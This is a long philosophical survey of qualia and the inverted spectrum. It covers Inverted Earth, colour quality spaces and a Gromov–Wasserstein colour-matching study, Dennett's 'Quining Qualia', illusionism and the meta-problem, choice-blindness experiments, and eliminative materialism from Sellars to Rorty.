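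2. Scientists knock you out, put colour-inverting lenses in your eyes and take you there.
3. You wake up and notice nothing odd. The lenses cancel the change in the surroundings, so the yellow sky looks to you just as the blue sky did at home.
4. At first you are wrong about the sky, because you believe that it is blue.
5. After many years among the inhabitants, your word "blue" comes to mean yellow, as theirs does. Your experience of the sky comes to represent yellow too, since yellow things now regularly cause it.
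6. The sky has looked the same to you all along.
7. So what your experience represents has changed, while what it is like has not.

For step 5, Block borrowed an analogy from Martin Davies. If you could recognise Margaret Thatcher and then moved to a planet with a double of her, your thought "that's Thatcher" when you saw the double would at first be mistaken. After enough encounters, the thought would be about the double and would be correct.

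Representationalists can deny that the content of visual experience changes when the meanings of words do. Theories that tie a state's function to evolution support this denial, because living elsewhere for a few decades doesn't change the history of your species. But this implies that you misperceive the colour of everything for the rest of your life, however well you get around. Representationalists can instead identify how things look with another kind of content, which depends only on what is inside the head. But then they can no longer explain how things look by how perception tracks the surroundings.

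Dretske, Tye and Lycan instead reject step 6. They hold that what an experience is like depends partly on the outside world, so two people who matched molecule for molecule could have different experiences. On this reply, the look of the sky changes from blue to yellow over the years, and you don't notice. You can't check by remembering the old sky, since what your memories represent may have changed too. The reply is therefore consistent, but it means introspection could miss a complete reversal of the colours. That is hard to reconcile with Harman's argument, which relied on introspection to reveal every felt feature of an experience.

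Bartlett, in *On the correct treatment of Inverted Earth*, thinks confusion over who has to prove what has hurt the debate. He argues that Inverted Earth is a more serious problem for theories based on causal covariation than even their critics suppose. It is a less serious problem for theories based on evolved functions, because they can avoid step 5.

### Placing colours by their similarities

Austen Clark and David Rosenthal identify a colour quality by its place in a quality space, a map on which each point is a colour and the distance between two points represents how different the colours look. Orange lies between red and yellow, and pink is nearer to red than to green. Rosenthal builds the map by testing which stimuli a creature can tell apart, which an experimenter can do without asking about inner feelings. He also thinks that unconscious perception can have these qualities.

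This works only if each colour has a place that no other colour could fill. In another version of the Anna and Ben case, only red and green are swapped for Ben, while lemons and the sky look the same to both of them. The numbers below are invented, and a higher number means that two things look more different. In the even space, neighbouring colours are all 4 apart. In the uneven space, red is 4 from yellow, yellow is 3 from green, green is 5 from blue, and blue is 6 from red.

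| Things compared | Even space: Anna | Even space: Ben | Uneven space: Anna | Uneven space: Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato and lemon | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Tomato and grass | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Tomato and sky | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Lemon and grass | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Lemon and sky | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Grass and sky | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

In the even space, Anna and Ben give the same answer every time, so no similarity test could tell them apart. In the uneven space, they disagree about four of the six pairs. For example, Anna finds the lemon closer to the grass than to the tomato, and Ben finds the reverse.

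Human colour space is uneven. People can distinguish more steps between blue and red than between yellow and green. The most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid blues, and dark yellow looks brown while dark blue still looks blue. Byrne concludes that Locke's case would be detectable if the inverted person were otherwise normal. This means detectable in principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia* explain, and the differences could be extremely subtle.

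Defenders of inversion reply that some other creature could have a symmetrical space. Shoemaker gave the example of someone who sees only black, white and grey, with light and dark reversed. Block says that if inversion is possible for any creature with colour experience, functionalism is false, whatever is true of humans. David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon argue that every possible quality space must be asymmetrical, which would rule out those creatures.

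Asymmetry also doesn't rule out the possibility that Ben has a wholly different set of qualities from Anna. The table assumes that he has the same qualities in a different arrangement. If his qualities were all different but had exactly the same distances between them as hers, his answers would match hers even in the uneven space. Anyone who identifies a quality with its place in the structure will deny that this describes a real difference, but someone who thinks qualities are intrinsic will not.

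### Matching colour structures without colour names

*Is my "red" your "red"?* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the similarities among colours alone are enough to match one group's colours with another's. Such comparisons usually assume that my experience of a red patch corresponds to yours, and then check whether the similarities agree. The study drops that assumption, so one group's red could turn out to match another's green.

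The researchers analysed judgements about 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who described themselves as colour-blind and whose results on an online test agreed. Most of the second group probably had a red-green deficiency. Participants saw two coloured discs for a quarter of a second and rated how different they looked. No one could rate all 4,371 pairs, so the researchers pooled ratings from groups of 128 people. For each group, they placed the 93 colours as points in a space so that the distances between them matched the ratings as closely as possible.

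A program then used Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport to look for the best match between two groups' spaces, based only on the distances within each. Let D(i, j) be the distance between colours i and j in one group, and D′(k, l) the distance between colours k and l in the other. If the program matches i with k and j with l, it adds a penalty of (D(i, j) − D′(k, l))². It can also split a colour between several partners and weight the penalties accordingly. In the uneven space of the table, the correct match between two ordinary observers has a total penalty of 0, and swapping red with green has a total penalty of 4 if each pair counts once. In the even space both matches have a total penalty of 0, so the penalties do not distinguish the correct match from the swapped one.

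The researchers ran the program 200 times for each pair of groups, with different settings and starting points, and kept the match with the best score. They checked which colours it had paired only after choosing that match. The table shows how often the same colour was the program's best candidate, or among its top three or five, averaged over 20 random pairs of groups.

| Groups compared | Best candidate | Top three | Top five |
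|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

With 93 colours, many of them close neighbours, 51% is a strong result. It also suggests that human colour space is uneven enough for its structure to determine roughly where each colour belongs. If the space were evenly arranged, the program would have produced mirror-image matches about as often as correct ones.

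The low figure of 3.8% between typical and colour-blind groups does not mean that colour-blind people experience 96% of colours differently. In one such comparison, the two sets of distances still had a correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.88 between two typical groups. Kawakita and colleagues think the match probably failed because reds and greens lie close together for the colour-blind groups, although the overall structures are similar. In their simulations, pairs of structures with a correlation of about 0.7 matched anywhere from almost perfectly to no better than chance.

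Pooling results by group could hide differences between individuals. If one typical person in twenty had unusual colour experiences, each random group of 128 would contain about six such people, and the groups could still match. The researchers estimate that matching individuals would take more than 4,000 ratings from each person, but the typical participants each rated 162 pairs twice. Infobae's *Nuevas técnicas permiten analizar la estructura de las experiencias conscientes* (2026) reports that Naotsugu Tsuchiya, who helped lead the work, has since described people whose colour experience falls between the typical and colour-blind patterns.

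Ratings might reflect what people know about colours as well as how colours look. All the participants were native English speakers, and someone could rate orange as close to red partly because of what they have learned. Infobae reports that Tsuchiya's team has found similar patterns across cultures and ages despite differences in colour names, which makes learned knowledge less likely to be the whole explanation.

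Language models show more directly that matching structures don't establish matching experiences. In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2024), Kawakita and colleagues compared the human data with similarity judgements from OpenAI's GPT models. They could match GPT-4's structure to that of people with typical vision, but could match it to the colour-blind group's only at chance, about 1%. They treat a structural match as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences, and they did not conclude that GPT-4 has colour qualia.

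Even the necessary condition needs care. Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, points out that if each colour experience is defined by its relations to all the other colours, then one difference changes every experience in the structure. No two people's ratings are likely to agree exactly, so on a strict reading perhaps no two people share any colour experience. A looser reading, on which experiences can be more or less alike, fits the data better, and on that reading "is my red your red?" need not have a yes-or-no answer.

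## The case that qualia do not exist

Anna cannot look inside Ben's head to check whether red looks the same to him as it does to her. In "Quining Qualia", Dennett argues that she is hardly better able to check whether red looks the same to her now as it did last year. The title uses a verb from his joke dictionary of philosophers' names, in which to "quine" means to firmly deny the existence of something real.

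Dennett tells fifteen short stories, each meant to weaken the feeling that we know what we mean by qualia. He does not offer a formal proof because he thinks the everyday idea of qualia is too confused to appear in one. He also wants to shift the burden of proof, so that people who talk about qualia have to justify doing so, as a biologist today would have to justify invoking the special vital force that biologists once used to explain life.

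### Surgery, coffee and beer

Suppose that, like the man in the inverted-spectrum argument, you wake up to find that colours have swapped their looks, because pranksters have operated on your brain overnight. Dennett points out that the pranksters could have done it in two ways:

- They could have swapped the signals in your optic nerve, so that everything further along receives the opposite of what it used to. If you have qualia, this inverts them.
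- They could have left your colour processing alone and altered the memory links that you use to compare today's colours with yesterday's. In that case your qualia are the same as ever, and you misremember what they used to be.

You would be equally astonished either way, and nothing in your experience would favour one explanation over the other. This case attacks the claim that people know their qualia directly:

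1. If people know their qualia directly, they can tell by introspection alone whether their qualia changed overnight.
2. Only the first operation changes a person's qualia.
3. Introspection alone cannot tell the person which operation took place.
4. So people do not know their qualia directly.

Premise 1 is the weak point, because someone could know directly how the grass looks now and still need fallible memory to know how it looked yesterday. Dennett replies that if nothing follows from knowing "how it is with me right now", there is little point in claiming to know it. But this knowledge does seem to let you tell that a tomato lying on the grass looks different from the grass, without remembering yesterday's colours.

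In the next case, the change happens over years. Mr Chase and Mr Sanborn taste coffee for Maxwell House, and their job is to keep the flavour constant. When they started, both thought it was the best coffee in the world, but six years later neither likes it. Chase says the coffee tastes just as it always did, but he has become a more sophisticated drinker. Sanborn says his standards haven't changed, but something has gone wrong with his taste buds, so the coffee no longer tastes the way it used to.

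Either man could be wrong. Chase's qualia may have drifted too slowly for him to notice. Sanborn may be misremembering how the coffee tasted, as adults misremember the size of their childhood classroom. If Chase can't re-identify a coffee in a blind tasting after a few minutes, we should doubt his comparison over six years. But what a taster says and does depends both on how the coffee tastes to him and on how he reacts to that taste. If each has changed a little, behavioural tests cannot measure the two changes separately.

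Dennett argues that physiology can't settle whether a person's qualia have changed. He imagines that surgeons cross Chase's taste nerves so that sugar tastes salty, and that Chase gradually adapts until he behaves exactly as he did before. Suppose physiologists find that the adaptation happened in the process that compares new tastes with remembered ones. Sugar may still taste salty to Chase, with his memories changed to match, or the comparison may take place before the quale arises, so that sugar tastes sweet to him again. Even if the physiologists know every step between his tongue and his report, they can't tell at which step the quale appears.

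The case of the coffee tasters therefore challenges two of the four thick properties. Chase does not know directly whether his qualia have changed, because he has to guess or order tests. If the tests can answer the question, his qualia are not private either, since someone else could use the tests to learn more about them than he knows. If a believer in qualia insists that no test would ever reveal them, then Chase can't find out whether his have changed.

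Dennett uses beer to challenge the claim that qualia are intrinsic. People call beer an acquired taste. An experienced drinker might object that nobody could learn to like the taste of the first sip, and that he would have given beer up if it still tasted like that to him. If his enjoyment is part of how beer now tastes to him, the taste depends on his reactions and is not intrinsic. If it is not, he should be able to set his enjoyment aside and examine the taste that remains, which Chase could not reliably do. Dennett also imagines someone offering him a pill that would make him like cauliflower without changing how it tastes to him. He suspects that the offer is contradictory.

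This argument leaves open the possibility that learning to like beer *causes* its taste to change, as exercise causes a muscle to grow, and that the new taste is just as intrinsic as the old one. Dennett needs the stronger claim that there is no taste apart from the reactions, and he supports it with a real example. People who wear spectacles that turn everything upside down adapt well after several days. We could ask them whether their visual field has turned the right way up again or whether the rest of the mind has adjusted to an inverted one. Dennett sees no reason to think this question must have an answer, because a visual field is upright only in relation to how the person reaches, walks and judges. That is plausible for "upright", which already sounds like a relation, but harder to believe about "sweet".

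Dennett explains ineffability separately from these three cases. If you pluck the low E string of a guitar, the sound may seem simple and impossible to describe. If you then pluck the string while touching it lightly above the octave fret, you hear a higher, purer note. When you pluck the open string again, you can hear that higher note within the original sound. The sound had parts all along, and you have learned to describe one of them. Dennett compares experiences that are hard to describe to the edge of a torn cardboard box, which is so irregular that in practice we can only call it the shape that fits the other half. Such an experience is ineffable only in practice, because we could in principle describe all of it.

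### Not knowing whether a quale changed

A realist can accept much of this. You may not know whether your bedroom is warmer than it was last week, but it had a temperature both times. Similarly, Chase can't tell whether his coffee quale changed, but that does not show that he never had one.

The critical study *Dennett on Qualia and Consciousness* (1997) presents the realist as a fallibilist, someone who thinks we can be mistaken about how things seem to us. It defines belief in qualia broadly enough to allow that qualia might be physical or functional.

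Dennett compares Chase's opinion about his qualia with an untrained person's opinion about the temperature of a room. He thinks the comparison is a problem for the realist, because we learn about temperature from instruments, and a property known that way is not what people meant by "qualia". This is a good reason to give up the thick sense of the word, but it does not count against a realist who never claimed that qualia are private or directly known.

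Dennett replies that the thin sense is confused too, because people have no settled answer to whether "the way the coffee tastes" to Chase includes his dislike of it. But that could just mean that the phrase is vague. Mountains exist even though people disagree about where a mountain ends and a valley begins.

Ross (1993), in *Quining Qualia Quine's Way*, reported that Dennett had convinced him that there are no qualia, though not through his arguments. Ross was persuaded because Dennett could describe perception and reflection without mentioning qualia. He also agreed that we have no compelling evidence for qualia and that they don't reliably help explain anything. He feared that Dennett had "only wounded them". Ross's reasons seem better than the puzzle cases. They apply even to qualia that are neither private nor directly known, and the more recent case for illusionism depends on similar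 reasons.

### What illusionists deny and what they keep

Frankish denies that experiences have felt qualities, but he accepts that experiences exist, in the sense of mental states that our sensory systems produce. He also accepts our introspective awareness of them and all their effects on what we think and do. He even accepts that there is something it is like to see red, if this means that we represent our own seeing to ourselves.

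An illusionist can accept that experiences are real. Humphrey's favourite comparison is with an ungainly object designed by the psychologist Richard Gregory. From exactly the right angle, it looks like a solid Penrose triangle, a figure that could not exist in three dimensions. The viewer is looking at a real object and having a real illusion, but there is no impossible triangle. Illusionists think introspection gives us a similarly misleading view of our brains.

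Frankish does not want people to stop talking about how things feel. After a performance of *King Lear*, a theatregoer might say that Lear's anguish was heartbreaking. She is responding to a fiction, not calling the actor's gestures heartbreaking, and her remark makes sense even though there was no anguish on the stage. Frankish thinks everyday talk about felt qualities works in much the same way, except that most people don't realise they are talking about a fiction.

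His positive argument for illusionism runs roughly as follows:

1. Felt qualities resist physical explanation, and we can detect them only by introspection.
2. If something is anomalous in this way and we could be wrong about it, the simplest explanation is that it is an illusion.
3. We could be wrong about felt qualities. To think about them, remember them or report them, we have to represent them, and representations can be inaccurate.
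4. So felt qualities are probably an illusion.

Dualists accept premise 1 and use it to argue that physics is incomplete. Physicalist realists usually reject the first half of that premise, or say that the difficulty comes from our concepts. The most direct way to resist the argument is to reject premise 3 by claiming that we are acquainted with our qualia so closely that we cannot be wrong about them. Frankish replies that this would not help anyone who wanted to talk about qualia. Even if Anna were infallibly acquainted with her red, her beliefs and statements about it would still come from ordinary, fallible brain processes, so the acquaintance could not make them certain.

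Realists often complain that illusionists attack only an exaggerated idea of consciousness. In *New essay in draft* (2016), Eric Schwitzgebel tries to define consciousness by example. Sensory experiences, mental images, vivid emotions and dreams are conscious, while the release of growth hormone is not. He thinks this definition doesn't commit anyone to dualism or to the view that consciousness is private or infallibly known, and that even cautious philosophers should agree that consciousness in this sense exists.

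Kammerer (2025), in *Defining consciousness and denying its existence*, argues that such definitions only seem innocent. They lead us to a concept that already contains the troublesome features, so illusionists can deny that anything fits it without misrepresenting their opponents. One could test this by asking people what they would say if they learned that the feel of pain was an ordinary brain process that introspection simplifies. Their concept is innocent if they would accept that process as the feel, and loaded if they would object that the feel had been left out. The popularity of the zombie argument suggests that many philosophers, at least, would object.

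Kammerer also advises illusionists against redefining "consciousness" in order to keep saying that it exists. Frankish (2024), in *The ethical implications of illusionism*, prefers to say that illusionism does not deny consciousness. Both agree that nothing has felt qualities, and they differ mostly over how to use the word "consciousness".

If illusionism means that no one really feels pain, cruelty may seem to do no harm. Balog (2023) argues in *The Abolition of Phenomena* that illusionism undermines the moral concerns of the people who hold it. Frankish answers that consciousness still gives rise to ethical value, and that illusionists only offer a different account of what consciousness is and why it matters. An illusionist could say, for example, that pain is bad because it disrupts a person's thoughts and desires. If Balog is right, we have a reason to hope illusionism is false, but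 not evidence that it is. She also argues separately that we can reject illusionism without empirical investigation.

### Does an illusion of experience have to be an experience?

Many people think that illusionism refutes itself. Water can seem to be on the road ahead when there is none. But if you seem to be in pain, the objection goes, then you are in pain. John Searle wrote that in the case of consciousness, the appearance *is* the reality. Applied to the look of grass, the objection is:

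1. If felt green is an illusion, then it seems to people that they have experiences with a felt green.
2. If it seems to someone that she has an experience with a felt green, then she has one.
3. So if felt green is an illusion, people have experiences with a felt green.

Frankish rejects premise 2 because "seems" can mean two things. If it means that she has an inner experience with a green feel, premise 2 is trivially true, but then illusionists reject premise 1. When illusionists say that felt green seems to exist, they mean that people represent themselves as having it, or judge that they have it. Representing something does not require having it. A robot's monitoring routine could log "felt green present" when the machine had no felt green, just as it could log "battery full" when the battery was empty.

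The objector may answer that a log entry is nothing like the vivid green of a lawn, and that only a representation that itself felt green could produce such a convincing illusion. Illusionists also deny that the representation must feel green. They say that what an introspective state represents depends on its causes and effects, and that one of its effects is to make us insist on how vivid the green is.

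Those who deny that qualia exist still have to explain how we came to represent felt qualities if nothing has ever had one. Joseph Levine doubts that they can account for how rich and specific our thoughts about these qualities are. He suggests that when we think about what an experience is like, the quality itself is part of the thought. Frankish replies that a symbol does not stand for a thing just because it contains that thing. For example, a word printed in ink that contains iron filings does not mean "iron" for that reason.

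Frankish suggests that we combine a general idea of a simple, directly known inner quality with an ability to recognise particular brain states. We then think "*this* kind of inner quality", as a trusting guest at a séance might think "*this* kind of ectoplasm" when looking at something else, perhaps a piece of muslin. This roughly indicates how such a thought could arise, but leaves most of the detail unexplained.

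A subtler version of the objection concerns how cautious a report can be. If I doubt that there is a green patch on the wall, I can say instead that there *seems* to be one, but it would be odd to retreat further and say that there seems to seem to be one. Frankish agrees that we have no everyday way of correcting sincere reports of this kind. He thinks our authority over them may be like a novelist's authority over her characters. Nobody can correct Dostoevsky about the colour of Raskolnikov's hair, because he invented it rather than observed it.

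Even Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, agrees that illusionism is coherent. He points out that people tend to judge that they see their whole visual field in detail, although they don't. This mistake can simply be a false judgement, without any experience of detail. Illusionists think we are mistaken in the same way whenever we judge that an experience has a felt quality.

Chalmers nevertheless thinks illusionism is false, because people sometimes feel pain, and if illusionism were true they wouldn't. He compares this argument to G. E. Moore's attempt to prove that an external world exists by holding up his hands. An illusionist might say that people do feel pain, if "feel" means registering damage and wanting it to stop. Chalmers replies that pain *hurts*, and that illusionists should admit they are denying this obvious fact.

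An illusionist can point out that her theory predicts that Chalmers will find it obvious that people feel pain. Chalmers accepts this, but says his evidence is that people do feel pain, not that he finds it obvious. In *How can you be so sure?* (2022), Kammerer argues that the premise about pain lacks the kind of support this argument needs. Frankish, in *Not Disillusioned* (2016), concedes that the intuition is powerful but thinks the rational policy, for now, is not to trust it.

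The two sides disagree about whether someone can use a claim as evidence when the other side can explain why he would believe it whether or not it was true. Such an explanation would usually make us cautious about the belief. If a drug made everyone who took it certain that they were being watched, a person who had taken it should discount that certainty. But we can learn about the drug without relying on the feeling it causes. Chalmers would say that nothing we know about the brain is as secure as our knowledge that pain hurts.

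### The meta-problem and the debunking argument

Both sides can investigate the meta-problem, which is the problem of explaining why people judge that consciousness is hard to explain. Chalmers includes the judgements that experience could not be physical, that Mary learns something when she leaves her room, and that your red might be my green. He wants a topic-neutral explanation, one that does not mention consciousness or qualia but could refer to neurons, computations or evolutionary history. Since saying and judging are things brains do, he regards this as one of the "easy" problems, however long it takes to solve.

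It is not yet clear how many people share these judgements. Chalmers cites a 2018 study by Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo, in which people judged that phenomena tied to subjective experience would be harder for science to explain. He knew of no experiments that had asked ordinary people about zombies or Mary.

Suppose that scientists solve the meta-problem and that their explanation never mentions qualia. Chalmers considers the following argument:

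1. There is a correct explanation of our beliefs about consciousness that is independent of consciousness.
2. If so, those beliefs are not justified.
3. So our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument. If you believe that it is raining in Lima only because a coin came up heads, you may be right, but you have no good reason for your belief. People have used similar arguments against belief in God and in objective moral truths. If it succeeds, the argument would leave us with little reason to think that qualia exist, though it would not show that they don't.

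Chalmers replies on behalf of realists who think consciousness is not physical. First, scientists might explain why we say, and are disposed to judge, that we are conscious without fully explaining our beliefs. He thinks our beliefs about our experiences are partly made up of those experiences, so a being without experience could not have the same beliefs. Second, he thinks we are directly acquainted with our experiences, and that this acquaintance justifies our beliefs about them, whatever caused those beliefs.

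His third reply is that "independent" can mean different things. A physicist could explain your belief that there is a table in front of you by describing particles, light and neurons, without using the word "table". That wouldn't undermine your belief, because some of those particles make up the table, which caused your belief. The debunking argument requires an explanation in which consciousness neither causes our beliefs nor makes up any of their causes, not merely one that doesn't mention consciousness.

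A revised argument avoids the first two replies. It concerns our dispositions to judge and report, which a zombie could share, and it asks whether they are right by luck instead of whether our beliefs are justified:

1. Our dispositions to make judgements about consciousness have an explanation that is independent of consciousness.
2. If so, and if the judgements are correct, it is a coincidence that they are correct.
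3. It is not a coincidence.
4. So the judgements are not correct.

Chalmers finds this harder to dismiss. He quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who complained that, on Chalmers's theory, the physical Chalmers writes papers about consciousness for no valid reason, and the papers turn out to be right by a separate miracle. Chalmers thinks the best answer is that consciousness itself carries out the processes that lead us to talk about it. He admits it can still seem lucky that consciousness, rather than something else with the same structure, plays this role. He says neither realists nor illusionists have a fully satisfactory answer to the charge that their view is absurd.

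Physicalist realists can answer the debunking argument more easily. If the quale *is* a brain state, and that state causes us to report it, no coincidence needs explaining. Papineau, in *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'*, complains that Chalmers overlooks what ordinary physicalism can offer here. But the reply protects only some of our beliefs. If a pattern of neural firing causes Anna to believe that she has a simple inner redness, the firing may justify her in thinking that she is in *some* state, but not that the state is simple or has any feature a neuroscientist could not find. So the debunking argument is strong against thick qualia but has little force against thin ones unless they are non-physical.

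Some philosophers doubt that solving the meta-problem would settle whether qualia exist. White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, argues that each of the main views can explain in its own way why people find consciousness puzzling, and that we cannot tell which explanation is correct. That may be too pessimistic, since an explanation could fail to predict who finds consciousness puzzling or when. White's doubt is more plausible when applied to whether we can infer that a judgement is true or false from what caused it.

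In *What is at Stake in Illusionism?*, James Tartaglia agrees that physicalists should be illusionists. But he objects that if physicalism is true, debunking our judgements about consciousness leaves them without a rational basis and also undermines our picture of the physical world, because scientists rely on how things look to them when they read their instruments. An illusionist can answer that a scientist only needs her eyes to respond reliably to the dial, which a camera can also do. Tartaglia accepts illusionism and rejects physicalism.

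### How well people know their own minds

Illusionism requires that people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, reported an error people make about their own choices. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and, on some trials, asked the participant to explain the choice. In three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

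Participants noticed the swap at the time in 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including swaps they mentioned afterwards, the total was at most 26%. They were no more likely to notice when the two faces looked less alike. Their explanations were about as long, detailed and confident as those for real choices, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness. According to Futility Closet's *Choice Blindness* (2021), 84% of participants said in interviews afterwards that they would have noticed such a swap.

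In an experiment on taste, which is closer to the case of Chase and Sanborn, members of the same group secretly swapped samples of jam and tea. People noticed no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. If people can mistake grapefruit for cinnamon-apple moments after tasting both, it is hard to see why we should trust Chase's memory of a taste from six years ago.

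But participants may have noticed more than they said. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* by measuring pupils, which widen when people are surprised. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between photographs on a computer, and the program swapped the chosen picture in 8 of 30 trials. Participants looked at each picture for five seconds before explaining their choice. Afterwards the researchers revealed the trick and asked them to identify the swapped trials. A second experiment, with 23 people, used faces. In both experiments people had noticed swaps without reporting them, and their pupils widened more on swapped trials whether or not they reported anything.

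Grassi and colleagues conclude that people often detect the swap but hesitate to mention it. Other results fit this explanation. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents reported about 10% of manipulations immediately but about 56% when researchers asked afterwards. Younger children choosing between toys reported about half immediately and few more later, perhaps because they were less polite, although their task was also different. Politeness may not fully explain the missed swaps. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people detected 34% of swaps with neutral faces but only 18% with sad ones, even counting those they reported afterwards.

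The pupil results are also ambiguous, because a brain could register a mismatch, and the pupils could widen, without the person being aware of it. Identifying swaps afterwards is not conclusive either, because someone who has just learned about the trick can guess. Only 11 people in the first experiment provided usable pupil data for swaps that they reported neither at the time nor later, and those trials matter most for deciding whether anyone was really "blind".

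Even on the original interpretation, choice blindness mainly concerns what people chose and why. Someone can be wrong about why she preferred a face while being right about how it looks to her now. Patients with damaged colour vision provide a more direct test. Dennett discusses several:

- One patient saw colours normally to the right of centre but only shades of grey to the left. He was well aware of the problem.
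- A patient studied by Norman Geschwind and Michael Fusillo could sort colours without error and match them to each other. He could not name the colours he saw or pick out a colour when he heard its name. He was unaware of any difficulty, and never answered "I don't know".
- A third patient complained that everything looked black or grey. When asked to guess the colours of paler or darker things that he had called grey, off-white or black, he was right about half the time.

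We cannot safely conclude that the first patient had lost half his colour qualia and the second only some words, because the first patient's doctors reported no test of whether he could sort colours on his left side. If he could have sorted them while insisting that they all looked grey, we would have to decide whether to trust what he said or how he sorted. Dennett found that philosophers who thought the answer obvious gave different answers, and he took this as evidence that the concept of qualia is no use here. *Dennett on Qualia and Consciousness* rejects the demand that a theory of qualia should settle such cases. That seems fair, since people can have a property even when nobody knows how to test for it. But the cases make it hard to maintain that a sincere report about one's own colour experience must be right.

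This gives some support to illusionists, who need introspection to be fallible. But the errors illusionists describe are much larger. A participant in the photograph experiment can compare the two faces and see what happened, and doctors can check a patient's report against how he sorts coloured objects. If illusionists are right, introspection misleads nearly everyone about the same thing throughout their lives, and introspecting again does not correct the error.

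## Redescribing experience in physical terms

A good physical account of the brain might correct the error that illusionists describe, though more introspection would not. If neuroscientists could describe everything that happens in Anna's nerves when she burns her hand, they could restate her report "I am in pain" in physical terms. Philosophers in this debate usually write as if pain were the firing of C-fibres, a type of slow nerve fibre. The real physiology is more complicated, but the arguments don't depend on the details.

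The new description could do three different things:

- It could **identify** pain with the firing. Lightning turned out to be an electrical discharge, and nobody concluded that there had never been any lightning.
- It could **replace** pain, so that there was only ever the firing. Scientists once explained heat by a fluid called caloric that flowed from hot things to cold ones. They now explain it by the motion of molecules and say that caloric never existed.
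- It could **add a second vocabulary** for one thing. Physicists found that the A above middle C is an oscillation of the air at 440 hertz, but musicians kept their names for the notes.

Someone who identifies experiences with physical states can still describe them in both vocabularies, since one thing can have two names. Whether to keep both is a decision about how to talk, which depends mostly on convenience, whereas the identification is a claim about the world.

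Paul Churchland (1985), in *Reduction, Qualia, and the Direct Introspection of Brain States*, proposed a way to choose between identification and replacement. We check whether the new theory, perhaps with some simplifying assumptions, implies close counterparts of the old theory's principles. If it does, the reduction is smooth, and we can say the old theory described something real. The laws relating a gas's temperature to its pressure have such counterparts, so temperature in a gas is the average kinetic energy of its molecules. If the match is rough, we should say that the things in the old theory don't exist. Caloric theory, for example, made some good predictions, but nothing in the modern theory corresponds to its fluid of heat.

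For pain, the relevant principles are everyday beliefs, for example that injuries cause pain and that people in pain want relief. Churchland thought that only future neuroscience could show how many of them have counterparts. The beliefs about injury and relief might survive while the belief that pain has a private, intrinsic quality does not.

### How talk of sensations could have begun

Replacing pain sounds absurd partly because pain seems so unlike caloric. Scientists proposed caloric to explain something, whereas people simply notice their pains. In 1956 Wilfrid Sellars told a story that weakens this contrast:

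1. Our imaginary ancestors can talk about tomatoes, people and what people do, but have no words for thoughts or sensations.
2. A theorist named Jones notices that people behave intelligently even when they are silent. He suggests that inner episodes, somewhat like silent speech, cause this behaviour.
3. People sometimes say that there is a red triangle in front of them when there isn't one. To explain this, Jones proposes "impressions", inner states that normally occur when someone sees a red triangle but can also occur without one.
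4. He teaches the others to work out which impressions someone is having from what that person says and does.
5. With practice, they learn to report their own impressions straight away, without studying their own behaviour.

So a word can start as part of a theory, and people can later use it without inference. Sellars did not conclude that thoughts and impressions are fictions. He rejected what he called the Myth of the Given, roughly the idea that an experience can give someone knowledge by itself, before she has learned any concepts. As Tartaglia explains it, experience helps cause our beliefs, but it doesn't follow that experience justifies them.

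The story explains how people might have acquired the word "impression". It does not show that nothing hurt before Jones came along.

### Dropping the word "pain"

Paul Feyerabend argued in two 1963 papers that if talk of sensations is a theory, a better theory could replace it. He warned materialists not to say that pains are brain processes, because the identity would also imply that some brain processes have whatever non-physical features pains have. He preferred to develop a physiology without mental terms and let it replace talk of sensations. Lycan and Pappas (1972), in *What is eliminative materialism?*, count him among the few philosophers who took it as established that sensations do not exist.

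In *Mind-Body Identity, Privacy, and Categories*, Richard Rorty (1965) imagined a tribe that blames each illness on a different demon. After eating sacred mushrooms, its witch-doctors see a fat red demon near people with pneumonia and a blue one with a long nose near epileptics. They give pneumonia patients a certain mould because they believe the red demon dislikes it.

Rorty imagines witch-doctors who say they see demons and blame them for disease. We would tell them that germs cause pneumonia and that they are hallucinating. A clever witch-doctor could reply that we have only shown that demons always accompany germs. Since his predictions come true, Rorty thinks we can only answer that our explanation is simpler without demons. If we kept demons, we would have to explain why only witch-doctors can see them and why germs can't cause disease alone.

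The tribe used the word "demon" both to explain illnesses and to report what the witch-doctors saw. We explain the illnesses by germs instead, and we call what the witch-doctors saw hallucinations. Rorty suggested that terms for brain processes could replace "pain" in both kinds of use. People would say "my C-fibres are firing" when they burned themselves, and scientists would use the same firing to explain why they cried out. He claimed only that we could make this change and still describe and predict everything as well as before. He did not expect anyone to make it, because it would be extremely inconvenient.

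He also described how people might learn to talk this way. Children could carry brain scanners that quietly played the right word whenever a certain process occurred in their brains. In 1979 Rorty imagined a planet of such people, the Antipodeans, whose science of neurology had advanced early and who had never acquired the idea of a mind. They report the firing of their nerves where we would report pains, and visiting philosophers from Earth cannot agree whether the Antipodeans have sensations.

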